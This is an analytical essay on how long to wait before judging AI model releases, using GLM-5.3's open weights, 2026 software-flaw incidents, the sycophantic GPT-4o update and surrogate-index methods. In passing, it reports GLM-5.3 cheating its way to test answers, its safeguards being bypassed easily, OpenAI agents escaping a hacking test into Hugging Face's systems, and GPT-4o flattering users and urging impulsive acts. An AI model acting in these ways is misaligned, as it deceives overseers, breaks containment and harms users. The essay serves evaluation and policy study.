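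Later assessments supported the warnings about what GLM-5.3 could do. On 17 September, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Anthropic then compared it with Mythos Preview on building complete attacks from known flaws in Chrome. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

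Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while none worked against Claude models with safeguards. The tests measured whether the model would agree to help, not whether an attack would have succeeded. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its caution was justified, though CAISI reached a similar conclusion.

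*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 30 October 2026) reported that the security company Irregular had found GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate tests. If a model reaches some answers by cheating, its benchmark scores may overstate its skill, but the cheating wouldn't deter a criminal from using it.

### Lambert's verdict after a month

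Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, had been sceptical of the warnings from the start. But in his first response to Mythos Preview, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that cyberattacks were a far more tangible danger than the ones people had feared from GPT-4.

By 6 October, he was more confident. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos seem so dangerous, yet more than a month after its weights were released there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also said that if Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents in that case, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. In his view, people who warned of unprecedented damage were making a testable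 prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

Lambert was right to ask for a testable prediction, but too little time had passed to test it. If Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, Lambert wrote 39 days later. With the invented delays from the earlier worked example, the public would by then know of less than 1% of the eventual incidents. Those delays may be much too long for hacking, but even if an incident took two months on average to happen and another month to become known, the public would know of less than a quarter of them.

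There was some reason to expect faster results. Arghire (2026) reported in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that attackers exploited a GitLab flaw within a day of its disclosure in September. According to Anthropic, developers also published versions of GLM-5.3 without its refusals within days. A skilled group could have been using the model by early September. A quiet month is therefore fair evidence against the immediate catastrophe that some of the more alarmed warnings had implied.

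The quiet September is much weaker evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic's partners had spent nearly five months repairing software, and many other companies had started doing the same with public models. If that work had removed the easiest targets by late August, the quiet September was partly an effect of the restricted release that Lambert thought unnecessary. If Schneier was right that defenders had fixed very little, September is a better guide to April, and Lambert's argument is stronger.

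Blanco notes that Lambert admitted he still had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years. He also argued that most publicly documented attacks with AI involved closed models. That is probably true, but misuse of hosted models is much easier to document, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 showed.

### What happened in October

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. A security team at Calif and another at Wiz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find two critical flaws in it and show that they were exploitable (Silcock, 2026, *Is this the new cyber normal?*). The flaws could let attackers run their own code on a server.

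The PHP Group had planned to release the patches on 22 October. After details leaked, it announced on 20 October that it would release them the next day, leaving administrators aware of a serious danger they could not yet fix. *PHP2Shell* (2026), in The Hacker News, also traces the emergency schedule to the leak. Silcock writes that attackers were already exploiting the flaws by the time the patches came out. Thousands of sites were affected, including Wikimedia's and much of the UK government's, and many operators shut down their servers.

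On 22 October, eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) reported that GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code, had fixed its second flaw of the month with the highest possible severity score. Administrators had already installed fixes from 12 October and had to update again. The flaw affected versions from the previous 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026). Someone tried to use it against the developers of Alpine Linux, who rebuilt their server, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

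People soon called the month "Black October". The label covers several kinds of event, and the evidence about AI is different for each.

| Event | Known role of AI | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP flaws | Defenders used it to find and test them | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon |
| Early attacks on PHP sites | Not established | Not established |
| Attempted attack on Alpine Linux | Not established | Not established |

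The named models most clearly linked to what happened in October are therefore two closed ones, which defenders used. Criminals may have used GLM-5.3 to turn the leaked details into an attack, but they could also have used another model or their own skill. These events are poor evidence either that publishing GLM-5.3's weights was a mistake or that the weights did no harm.

Some earlier incidents are more firmly linked to AI. In August, the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but this was before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. That case is unusually easy to attribute because OpenAI was running the models itself.

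The discovery of the PHP flaws also counts as a benefit. Two teams found the same flaws, which suggests that somebody less responsible would have found them before long. A criminal group that found them first could have attacked websites for months while nobody was preparing a fix.

### Other reasons for the cluster

Several things besides new models help explain why so much happened in one week. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for releasing a video of the attack and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. With better secrecy, the emergency might have been an ordinary, though urgent, update.

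The people responsible for PHP had known about at least one of the flaws since a 2024 audit, but they had more pressing problems, couldn't agree on a repair and didn't see how anyone could exploit it. Silcock thinks AI models are very good at turning such theoretical weaknesses into working attacks. Leaving the flaw alone may have been reasonable in 2024, but it looked like a serious mistake two years later because the tools had improved.

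Reported flaws have reached record numbers partly because of how flaws are catalogued. The international security forum FIRST now expects about 66,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026, after the count ran 46% above its February forecast. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, lists three causes that FIRST gives: AI-assisted discovery, a large rise in advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and another organisation's work through a backlog of older flaws that had never received a catalogue number.

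More repairs can also be good news. Microsoft patched more than 1,400 flaws in October, which Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considered a benefit of a "forced correction" (*CTO at NCSC Summary*, 2026). He wrote this a few days before the PHP emergency. The same summary mentions a cyberattack on the refrigerators of hundreds of French supermarkets, so serious attacks in October weren't limited to the software in the headlines.

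Fast exploitation also predated GLM-5.3. Arghire (2026), in *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, described a case on 20 August, about a week before the model's weights were due. Someone who looked only at events after the release could easily mistake this pattern for an effect of the release.

Some people doubt that the PHP flaws were as dangerous as they sounded. Silcock cites critics who say that AI models often produce attacks that work only under unrealistic conditions. The announcement was disruptive either way, because many operators judged the danger serious enough to take their sites offline.

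### Lambert's revision

On 25 October, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and hacking. Their notes for the episode, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), link to an update that the PHP flaws hadn't "caused a disaster yet". The "yet" is as important a qualification as the "so far" in OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2.

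Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) said that he "largely" stood by his argument of 6 October but was nervous about it. He wrote that he should have been more specific about what he meant by "fine", and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had reasonably predicted a new period of instability. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He thought "fine" suited readers who already expected a difficult period but was too mild for everyone else.

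He also reread the April warnings to check whether he had described them fairly. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. Lambert argued that what matters is how people hear a warning, regardless of its exact words. That is a fair point about public debate, and the press treated OpenAI's caveats about GPT-2 in much the same way, but a retrospective that scores a forecast has to use what the forecaster wrote.

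The events of October changed Lambert's tone more than they changed the evidence for his main claim. That claim was about open-weight models, while the best-documented use of AI in the PHP case involved closed ones. He could have said the events were irrelevant to his claim, but he instead treated them as a sign of how unstable software security had become, which is a broader and probably more useful question.

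Both sides had made predictions vague enough to reinterpret later. Lambert hadn't said how many incidents would make the world less than "fine", and the people who warned of disaster hadn't said how much damage they expected or by when. Lambert now distinguishes between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure "actually going down". That distinction would be a better test if somebody specified which systems would have to go down, for how long and by what date. On 30 October he thought the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products, but UK government sites had closed the week before, which shows how hard his distinction is to apply.

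### November and the next open-weight model

By November, attention was moving to how the labs tested their models. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argued on 13 November that faulty test environments had caused recent accidents during testing, and that established security standards could have prevented them. Thallam suggested that Congress could require developers to report such incidents. These reports would help outsiders judge what happens inside a lab but would reveal little about criminals running GLM-5.3 on their own computers.

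Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next strong open-weight model, had also arrived. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and Moonshot AI had promised to publish its weights by 4 November. GLM-5.3 had therefore been available for about ten weeks before criminals could download something stronger, and Lambert's first verdict covered fewer than six of those weeks. Anyone investigating an attack from 2027 will have to work out which of the two models the attackers used, and whether they would have succeeded without GLM-5.3.

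## Using early indicators instead of waiting

Lambert judged GLM-5.3 after 39 days, and about a month later Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model. Developers and governments deciding about the next release can't wait five years to judge the last one. They can instead use an early indicator, something measurable soon after release that stands in for a later outcome. Cancer researchers do this when they test whether a drug shrinks tumours, because finding out whether patients live longer would take years.

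### When an early measurement is good enough

An early indicator can replace the later outcome if the release affects that outcome only through the indicator, and if the relationship between the indicator and the outcome is the same for this release as it was for earlier ones.

A judge might try to predict five years of phishing from a model's first-month downloads. This prediction can fail if the release also helps a rival build a similar model, because criminals can use the rival's version without adding to the download count. It can also fail if the people downloading models have changed. Criminals seem to have had little interest in GPT-J in 2021, but by 2025 offenders were using new video generators as soon as developers published them, so a thousand downloads probably lead to more harm now than they did then. OpenAI relied partly on readers' credibility scores when it released GPT-2's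 larger versions, but nobody knew how much extra disinformation a higher score would bring.

A strong correlation between an early indicator and a long-term outcome in past data isn't enough to justify relying on the indicator, because a hidden cause may drive both. Suppose people with a lot of free time use an app heavily and also keep their subscriptions for years. The company sees that heavy users stay, so it makes the app harder to put down. Everyone then uses it more, gets tired of it and leaves sooner. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for results like this, where early engagement rises but long-term retention falls.

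### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to combine several early measurements into one prediction. It needs an experiment whose long-term results nobody knows yet, and a separate set of older records that contain both early and late outcomes. The older records don't have to show who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

1. Use the older records to work out how the late outcome depends on the early outcomes and on people's background.
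2. Apply that formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted late outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

The index is *μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], the expected late outcome *Y* for a person with early outcomes *s* and background *x*. For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If, in the older records, the graduation rate was 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point, the predicted increase in the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

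Athey and colleagues call the two conditions surrogacy and comparability. Smaller classes would violate surrogacy if they also taught children persistence, which helps them graduate but doesn't show up in test scores. The method also requires the treated and untreated groups to be alike at the start, apart from differences in recorded background, and random assignment meets this requirement.

The researchers tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. The Riverside experiment randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a group that couldn't use it. The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the next nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them, using the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

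| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Anyone who assumed after six quarters that the effect so far would last would have overstated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. The programme got people into work quickly, but much of their advantage then faded. The index allowed for this because the other places' records showed how weakly an early job predicted later employment. But with only one quarter of data, the index was much worse than the simple average, so even here more than a year of data was necessary.

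The researchers could also check the conditions because they had the late outcomes. Surrogacy clearly failed with data from three or fewer quarters but passed with six quarters. Comparability failed even with six, because people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early record and background. If that gap was much the same for treated and untreated people, subtracting one group's result from the other's would have cancelled it out, which may be why the index still came so close.

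The prediction depends heavily on the conditions. Without the surrogacy condition, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. In a real application, nobody can test surrogacy until the late outcomes arrive, so Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have already predicted late results correctly in several studies. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes such a check at a business, where researchers waited for the actual 18-month revenue and found that the index had predicted the effect well from the second month on.

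*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies judge lasting effects, describes a simpler method called an autosurrogate. It uses the early effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the late effect on the same measure. Dividing the AI incidents known at month 12 by 24%, as in the earlier worked example, is a similar shortcut. The 24% came from invented delays, so anyone judging a real release would need to get the figure from past releases.

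### Google's advertising experiments

Websites usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Showing more ads may bring in more money during a short test. But users who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness, and a test lasting a few days ends before this happens.

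Even in a longer test, seasonal effects and changes to the site can hide a small change in users' habits. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they avoided this problem. They gave one group the new version for months while another kept the old one, then showed both groups the same ads. If one group clicked less, the difference had to come from what its members had learned earlier.

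This gave no answer until the treatment had ended, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day, they showed the new version to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old one. This sample saw the same ads that day as the group with months of exposure, so the researchers could compare the two groups to track how users' habits were changing.

Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this was good for both users and the business. A company that relied on short revenue tests might have added more ads instead.

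Google did find early measurements that worked, though short-term revenue was not one of them. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had seen, measured by their relevance and by the pages they led to, predicted how willing people would be to click on ads in future.

Even Google had little data to build this model, because each data point was a study lasting about three months. The model also left out changes to the page's design, which the researchers found much harder to predict. Hohnhold and colleagues also point out that an experiment that compares users can't measure how a change affects advertisers. Similarly, an A/B test of a chatbot misses effects on people who aren't using it. If the new version writes better phishing emails, the users who ask for them may rate it highly, but the test doesn't measure the harm to the victims.

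### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times over the following year. The April 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The early indicators had mostly been good. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not specifically measure sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data than to the testers' concerns, and released the update.

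The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it wrote that launching had been "the wrong call".

OpenAI thinks the causes included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used such ratings to judge the A/B test, and good ratings are weaker evidence of quality when a model has been trained to get them. Ratings may have been a fair guide to quality while other training signals limited flattery. Once the update weakened those signals, the model could get better ratings without being more useful, so neither condition for an early indicator held.

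OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer test might have helped, but the thumbs-up ratings could have looked just as good after three months as after a week. A test for sycophancy could probably have found the problem in an afternoon. As with Google's ads, changing the measure may have mattered more than measuring for longer.

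OpenAI promised to add such tests and to block future launches over testers' doubts, even when A/B tests looked good. That seems sensible, since a delay of a few days does little harm. But one correct warning doesn't validate the testers' impressions as an indicator, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

### The later lawsuits

The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family alleged ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*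 (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine case. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and more lawsuits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in two days. These states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it tried to make users dependent.

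By 1 December, the California group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can argue that OpenAI is liable for a defect even if the company wasn't careless. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

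It would be easy to read these suits as the delayed harm of the April update, but they are about much more than that.

| What people are judging | Time in use | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The April 2025 update | About five days | OpenAI's own finding that it was too sycophantic |
| GPT-4o as a whole | From May 2024 | Lawsuits that call it a defective product |
| ChatGPT with all its models | From November 2022 | States' claims that OpenAI misled people about safety |

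*Case Update*, from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the coordinated cases as being about GPT-4o in general. One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the update. His father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. OpenAI's records should show which version answered each user, so courts can separate the update from the rest of GPT-4o.

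The number of suits is a poor measure of harm because it depends on publicity and on how many families find a lawyer, and the claims remain allegations until a court decides. Still, a retrospective on GPT-4o after one year, in May 2025, could have covered the failed update but none of the coordinated proceedings. OpenAI took a week to reach a verdict on the update, which still looks right, but whether the release of GPT-4o as a whole went well is unsettled after two and a half years.

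### What could indicate misuse early

To assess deliberate misuse, an evaluator could look at five indicators in a model's first months. They occur at different points between a release and a known harm, and each is incomplete.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | How widely people are adopting the model | Copies that people pass on; what anyone does with the model |
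| Modified versions | Whether people have removed safeguards or built tools | Private versions; whether anyone uses the public ones for harm |
| Forum discussion | Criminals' interest and know-how | Private groups; sellers' exaggerations |
| Blocked attempts | Attempts to misuse a hosted model | Attempts that succeed; all use of downloaded copies |
| Incident reports | Actual harm | Harm that is hidden, recent or not linked to the model |

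Download counts can also overstate use, because automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly. Forum posts can make a tool look more dangerous than it is, as with the WormGPT imitators that some users called scams.

The number of blocked attempts is especially easy to misread. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month, and the developer improves its filter so that it stops 90% of them instead of half. Blocked attempts rise from 500 to 900, which looks like a growing problem, but successful attempts fall from 500 to 100. To interpret the count, the developer needs to know what share of attempts the filter catches, which it can estimate by sending disguised test requests through the filter.

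A developer can detect a dangerous user and still fail to prevent harm. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In lawsuits described by Michigan Public (2026), victims' families say OpenAI had earlier flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the authorities. Later suits claim that public relations officials overrode the safety team's advice to report it. OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the families are right about the flag, this case would have counted as a successful detection in a tally of flagged accounts.

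Incident reports come closest to the outcome that matters, but early ones are censored evidence.

### Which indicators support a provisional verdict

A verdict is provisional if someone gives it before most of the relevant harm or benefit could have become visible, and labels it as provisional. Early indicators can support a bad provisional verdict more easily than a good one. A few confirmed incidents set a minimum for gross harm, though the judge still has to ask whether they would have happened with another model. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, developers made public versions of it that don't refuse requests. These versions are good evidence that the model's safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence about how much crime will follow.

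A good provisional verdict on an open-weight model needs several indicators together, such as modest downloads, no criminal tools on sale and no incidents after an active search. The judge shouldn't treat these as independent checks, because a careful gang that keeps its tools and conversations private could escape all three. If each had a 50% chance of missing a criminal operation, the chance of all three missing it could be higher than the one in eight expected of independent checks. Forum discussion is best used to decide where to search, and blocked attempts help only with hosted models.

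None of this is a validated index for forecasting harm from early measurements. To build one, researchers would need many past releases with early measurements and reliable counts of later harm. Bernard, Lee and Wang tested the surrogate index on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, but an open-weight release has no untreated group, because everyone can download the model on the same day.

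The only models with five years of history in December 2026 are also those released by December 2021, before ChatGPT. Nobody reliably counted misuse of GPT-2, and even a perfect index for models of that period might fail the comparability condition today.

Updates to hosted chatbots are a more promising place to start because developers make them often, can assign them to users at random and could follow those users for months, as Google did. That could produce an index for effects such as dependence on a chatbot, but the index would still leave out people harmed by somebody else's use of the chatbot. Anyone who offers an index for open-weight misuse should be able to name past releases whose later harm it predicted correctly.

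## How to choose the evaluation window

Nobody can yet reliably use a model's first months to predict the harm it might cause over the following years, so anyone judging a release has to decide how long to wait. There are reasonable arguments for waiting a few months and for waiting several years.

### The argument for short windows

The case for judging a release after a few months has three premises:

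1. Developers decide on their next release within months.
2. Feedback has to arrive before that decision to make any difference.
3. It gets harder over time to tell which harms the release caused.

A verdict on a release may come too late for the next model but early enough for slower decisions by developers and governments. Releases follow each other quickly. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about ten weeks after releasing GLM-5.2, and Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public two months after announcing Claude Mythos Preview. But a developer's policy of publishing weights may cover many models, and a law on open-weight releases may take years to pass and then stay in force for decades.

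Policy evaluators agree that feedback should be timely. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guide to evaluating its policies, recommends planning evaluations around known decision points and says that evaluators have the best chance of influencing decisions while officials are still carrying out a policy. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* points out that the version of an AI that researchers tested may be outdated by the time the results arrive, which is a further reason to hurry.

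But the evidence for an early answer may not exist, even when one is needed. HM Treasury accepts that a deadline may affect how robust the evidence has to be, and it treats early testing as a way to learn and adapt rather than to reach a definitive judgement.

Late feedback can also be useful. Officials normally review a UK regulation within five years of its taking effect, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC Case Histories* (2025). The committee's *Progress stalls on post implementation reviews* (2026) says a review is still worthwhile after that long because circumstances may have changed and officials can simplify, amend or repeal the rule. A late judgment of a model release can likewise change how developers and governments treat later models.

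Harm gets harder to attribute to a particular release as time passes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a rival's model may soon offer criminals much the same help. This is a reason to stop counting harm eventually, but not after a few months. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, a judge who stopped at month 6 would have missed seven eighths of the attributable harm.

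### The argument for long windows

People who prefer to wait years before judging a release argue that serious harms can take a long time to appear, that nobody can take back open weights, and that some benefits also take time.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that only continuous monitoring can observe harms that build up gradually, such as people becoming dependent on an AI system, replacing human company with it, or losing skills. Lawmakers face similar delays. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) advises officials to collect at least three to four years of data on how a law works in practice before evaluating it, and says legislators often set deadlines too short for this.

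The Commission's reasoning applies to AI better than its numbers do. EU countries need time to put a new law into effect, and the law may then stay much the same for years. AI models change much faster. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model than GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published about ten weeks earlier. Serious harms can also happen quickly. In September, attackers exploited a GitLab flaw within a day of its disclosure. The premise supports a long window for slow harms, but not for all serious harms.

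Nobody can recall open weights, so a developer can't use a five-year verdict to undo the release. Irreversibility is therefore mainly a reason to collect more evidence before publishing, rather than to choose a long window. A long window is still useful because people can go on misusing the copies for years, whereas a developer can retire a hosted model, and because other people can still respond to what it reveals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that if a published model turns out to be unacceptably risky, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem. That could mean asking hosting sites to remove copies or helping likely victims to protect themselves.

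Some benefits of openness are also slow to appear. Tse and colleagues mention adapting models to languages that commercial developers neglect and research that needs access to a model's parameters, both of which can take years to produce results. Other benefits come quickly, such as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

The premises on both sides are mostly true if each is applied only to some harms, benefits and decisions. The two arguments conflict only if a release must be judged over a single window.

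### Several windows for one release

Public bodies use different windows for different questions. The European Commission may report on how countries are implementing a law one to three years after it takes effect, but says that such a report can't replace a full evaluation. An earlier review with little data can describe what has happened but not explain why. In an example from What Works Growth's *How to evaluate how long*, evaluators of a training scheme might check soon after the course ends if the aim is to get people into work, but might need to wait a year or more if the aim is long-run employment.

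The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends rapid evaluations of AI tools in public services during the roll-out, to decide whether to move to the next stage, and fuller evaluations later to measure medium- and long-term effects. Evaluators should state what each evaluation can show and whether its findings are likely to hold as the tool and its users change.

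Each evaluation window for a model release should likewise be tied to a question, a class of harm or benefit, and a decision. The lengths in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Question | Harm or benefit | Decision it informs | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards hold? | Public versions that no longer refuse requests | Whether to publish the next model's weights | Days to weeks |
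| Do attackers break into systems faster? | Attacks on recently disclosed flaws | How long to give defenders early access next time | 6 to 12 months |
| Do criminals build lasting businesses on it? | Fraud services and tools for making abuse imagery | Whether the law should restrict some releases | 3 to 5 years |
| Does long use harm people? | Dependence and lost skills | How to design chatbots and who should be liable | 2 to 5 years |
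| Does it save work? | Faster programming | Whether to offer it more widely | Months |
| Does it speed up research? | New medicines | Whether blocking biology questions is worth the cost | 10 years or more |

HM Treasury suggests about six or seven main questions for an evaluation. That also seems a sensible limit on the number of evaluation windows, because with thirty, someone could always find one that had just closed with a convenient result.

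Each window also needs enough of the right kind of use. *Timing and Duration of Exposure in Evaluations of Social Programs* (King and Behrman, 2009) separates how long a programme has been running from how long a person must take part before benefiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) similarly distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from wider use of a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Wider use can't always replace more time, or the reverse. A developer that gives a chatbot to ten times as many people for a month won't find out what a year of daily use does to somebody. It would also learn little about criminal misuse from a year of use by 50 vetted partners.

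### The 80% rule

One simple way to set the length of each window is to wait until about 80% of the expected effect should be visible. If a decision is due earlier, evaluators can give a provisional verdict and state how much of the effect should be visible by then. An effect is visible once the harm or benefit has happened and the public knows about it and can link it to the model.

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the delays. With the same assumptions as the earlier worked example, a mean latency of *a* months and a mean reporting delay of *b* months, the visible share at month *t* is

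1 − (*a*e^(−*t*/*a*) − *b*e^(−*t*/*b*)) / (*a* − *b*).

This example uses two invented classes of harm. The fast class has a mean latency of 3 months and a mean reporting delay of 2 months, which might suit attacks on recently disclosed software flaws. The slow class has a mean latency of 24 months and a mean reporting delay of 6 months, as in the earlier example. The last column of the table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the expected number of eventual incidents when the judge knows of none.

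| Share that should be visible | Fast class | Slow class | Most that silence leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 23 months | 6 |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 45 months | 3.8 |
| 90% | 10 months | 62 months | 3.3 |
| 95% | 12 months | 79 months | 3.2 |

The choice of 80% is a convention, but the last column gives some support for it. A judge who hears of no incidents can't rule out an expected total of 3, however long they wait. At 80%, the upper limit on the expected total is already down to 3.8, and lowering it to 3.3 takes another 17 months in the slow class. Choosing 75% or 85% would also be reasonable, but stopping at 20% would leave the limit at 15.

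Suppose the developer must decide on its next release at month 4. By then, about 48% of incidents in the fast class and 4% in the slow class should be visible. If no incidents are known, the judge can rule out more than about 6 eventual incidents in the fast class, but there could still be about 70 in the slow class. The fast-class result is a useful provisional finding, but the provisional verdict on slow harms should be "too early to judge". Reporting "no evidence of harm" would be accurate but would greatly overstate how much four months can show about them.

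The developer then has to base its decision about the next release on other evidence, such as pre-release tests, early indicators and the record of older models. If it releases a model every four months, it will release 11 more before the first one reaches its 45-month date. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable, so a series of "too early to judge" verdicts should make a developer more careful.

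Combining releases helps a little. Suppose the developer released models at months 0, 4 and 8, and at month 12 nobody knows of any slow-class incidents from any of them. The judge can then rule out more than about 7 eventual incidents per release, compared with 13 using the first release alone. This works only if the three models are about equally dangerous. Newer models are usually more capable, so a good record for the older ones may not apply to the newest.

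### What early evidence must show before access widens

A developer can act on weaker evidence if it can undo the next step. Hosted software is commonly updated through a *canary release*, in which a few users get the new version before everyone else. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes pairing canary releases with automatic tests for continuing the rollout and triggers for reversing it. A few days of good results may then be enough to widen access, because the developer can quickly restore the old version, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

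Suppose, using invented numbers, that widening access to a model brings a benefit of 10 if the model turns out harmless and a loss of 100 if it turns out harmful. With hosted access, the developer can notice the misuse and withdraw the model, which limits the loss to 20. If *p* is the chance that the model is harmful, widening hosted access is worthwhile on average when 10(1 − *p*) > 20*p*, which means *p* is below about 33%. Publishing the weights is worthwhile on average only when 10(1 − *p*) > 100*p*, which means *p* is below about 9%.

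Suppose pre-release tests leave a 25% chance that the model is harmful, meaning that it would eventually cause ten incidents. That is low enough for wider hosted access, but the chance must be below 9% before the developer can publish the weights. The developer offers hosted access for four months, and nobody hears of any incidents. If the harm belongs to the fast class, the chance falls to about 0.3%, and the developer can publish. If it belongs to the slow class, the chance falls only to 18%, and getting it below 9% would take about eight months without a known incident. That is still far less than the 45 months needed for a full verdict, because the developer needs only enough evidence to get below the limit.

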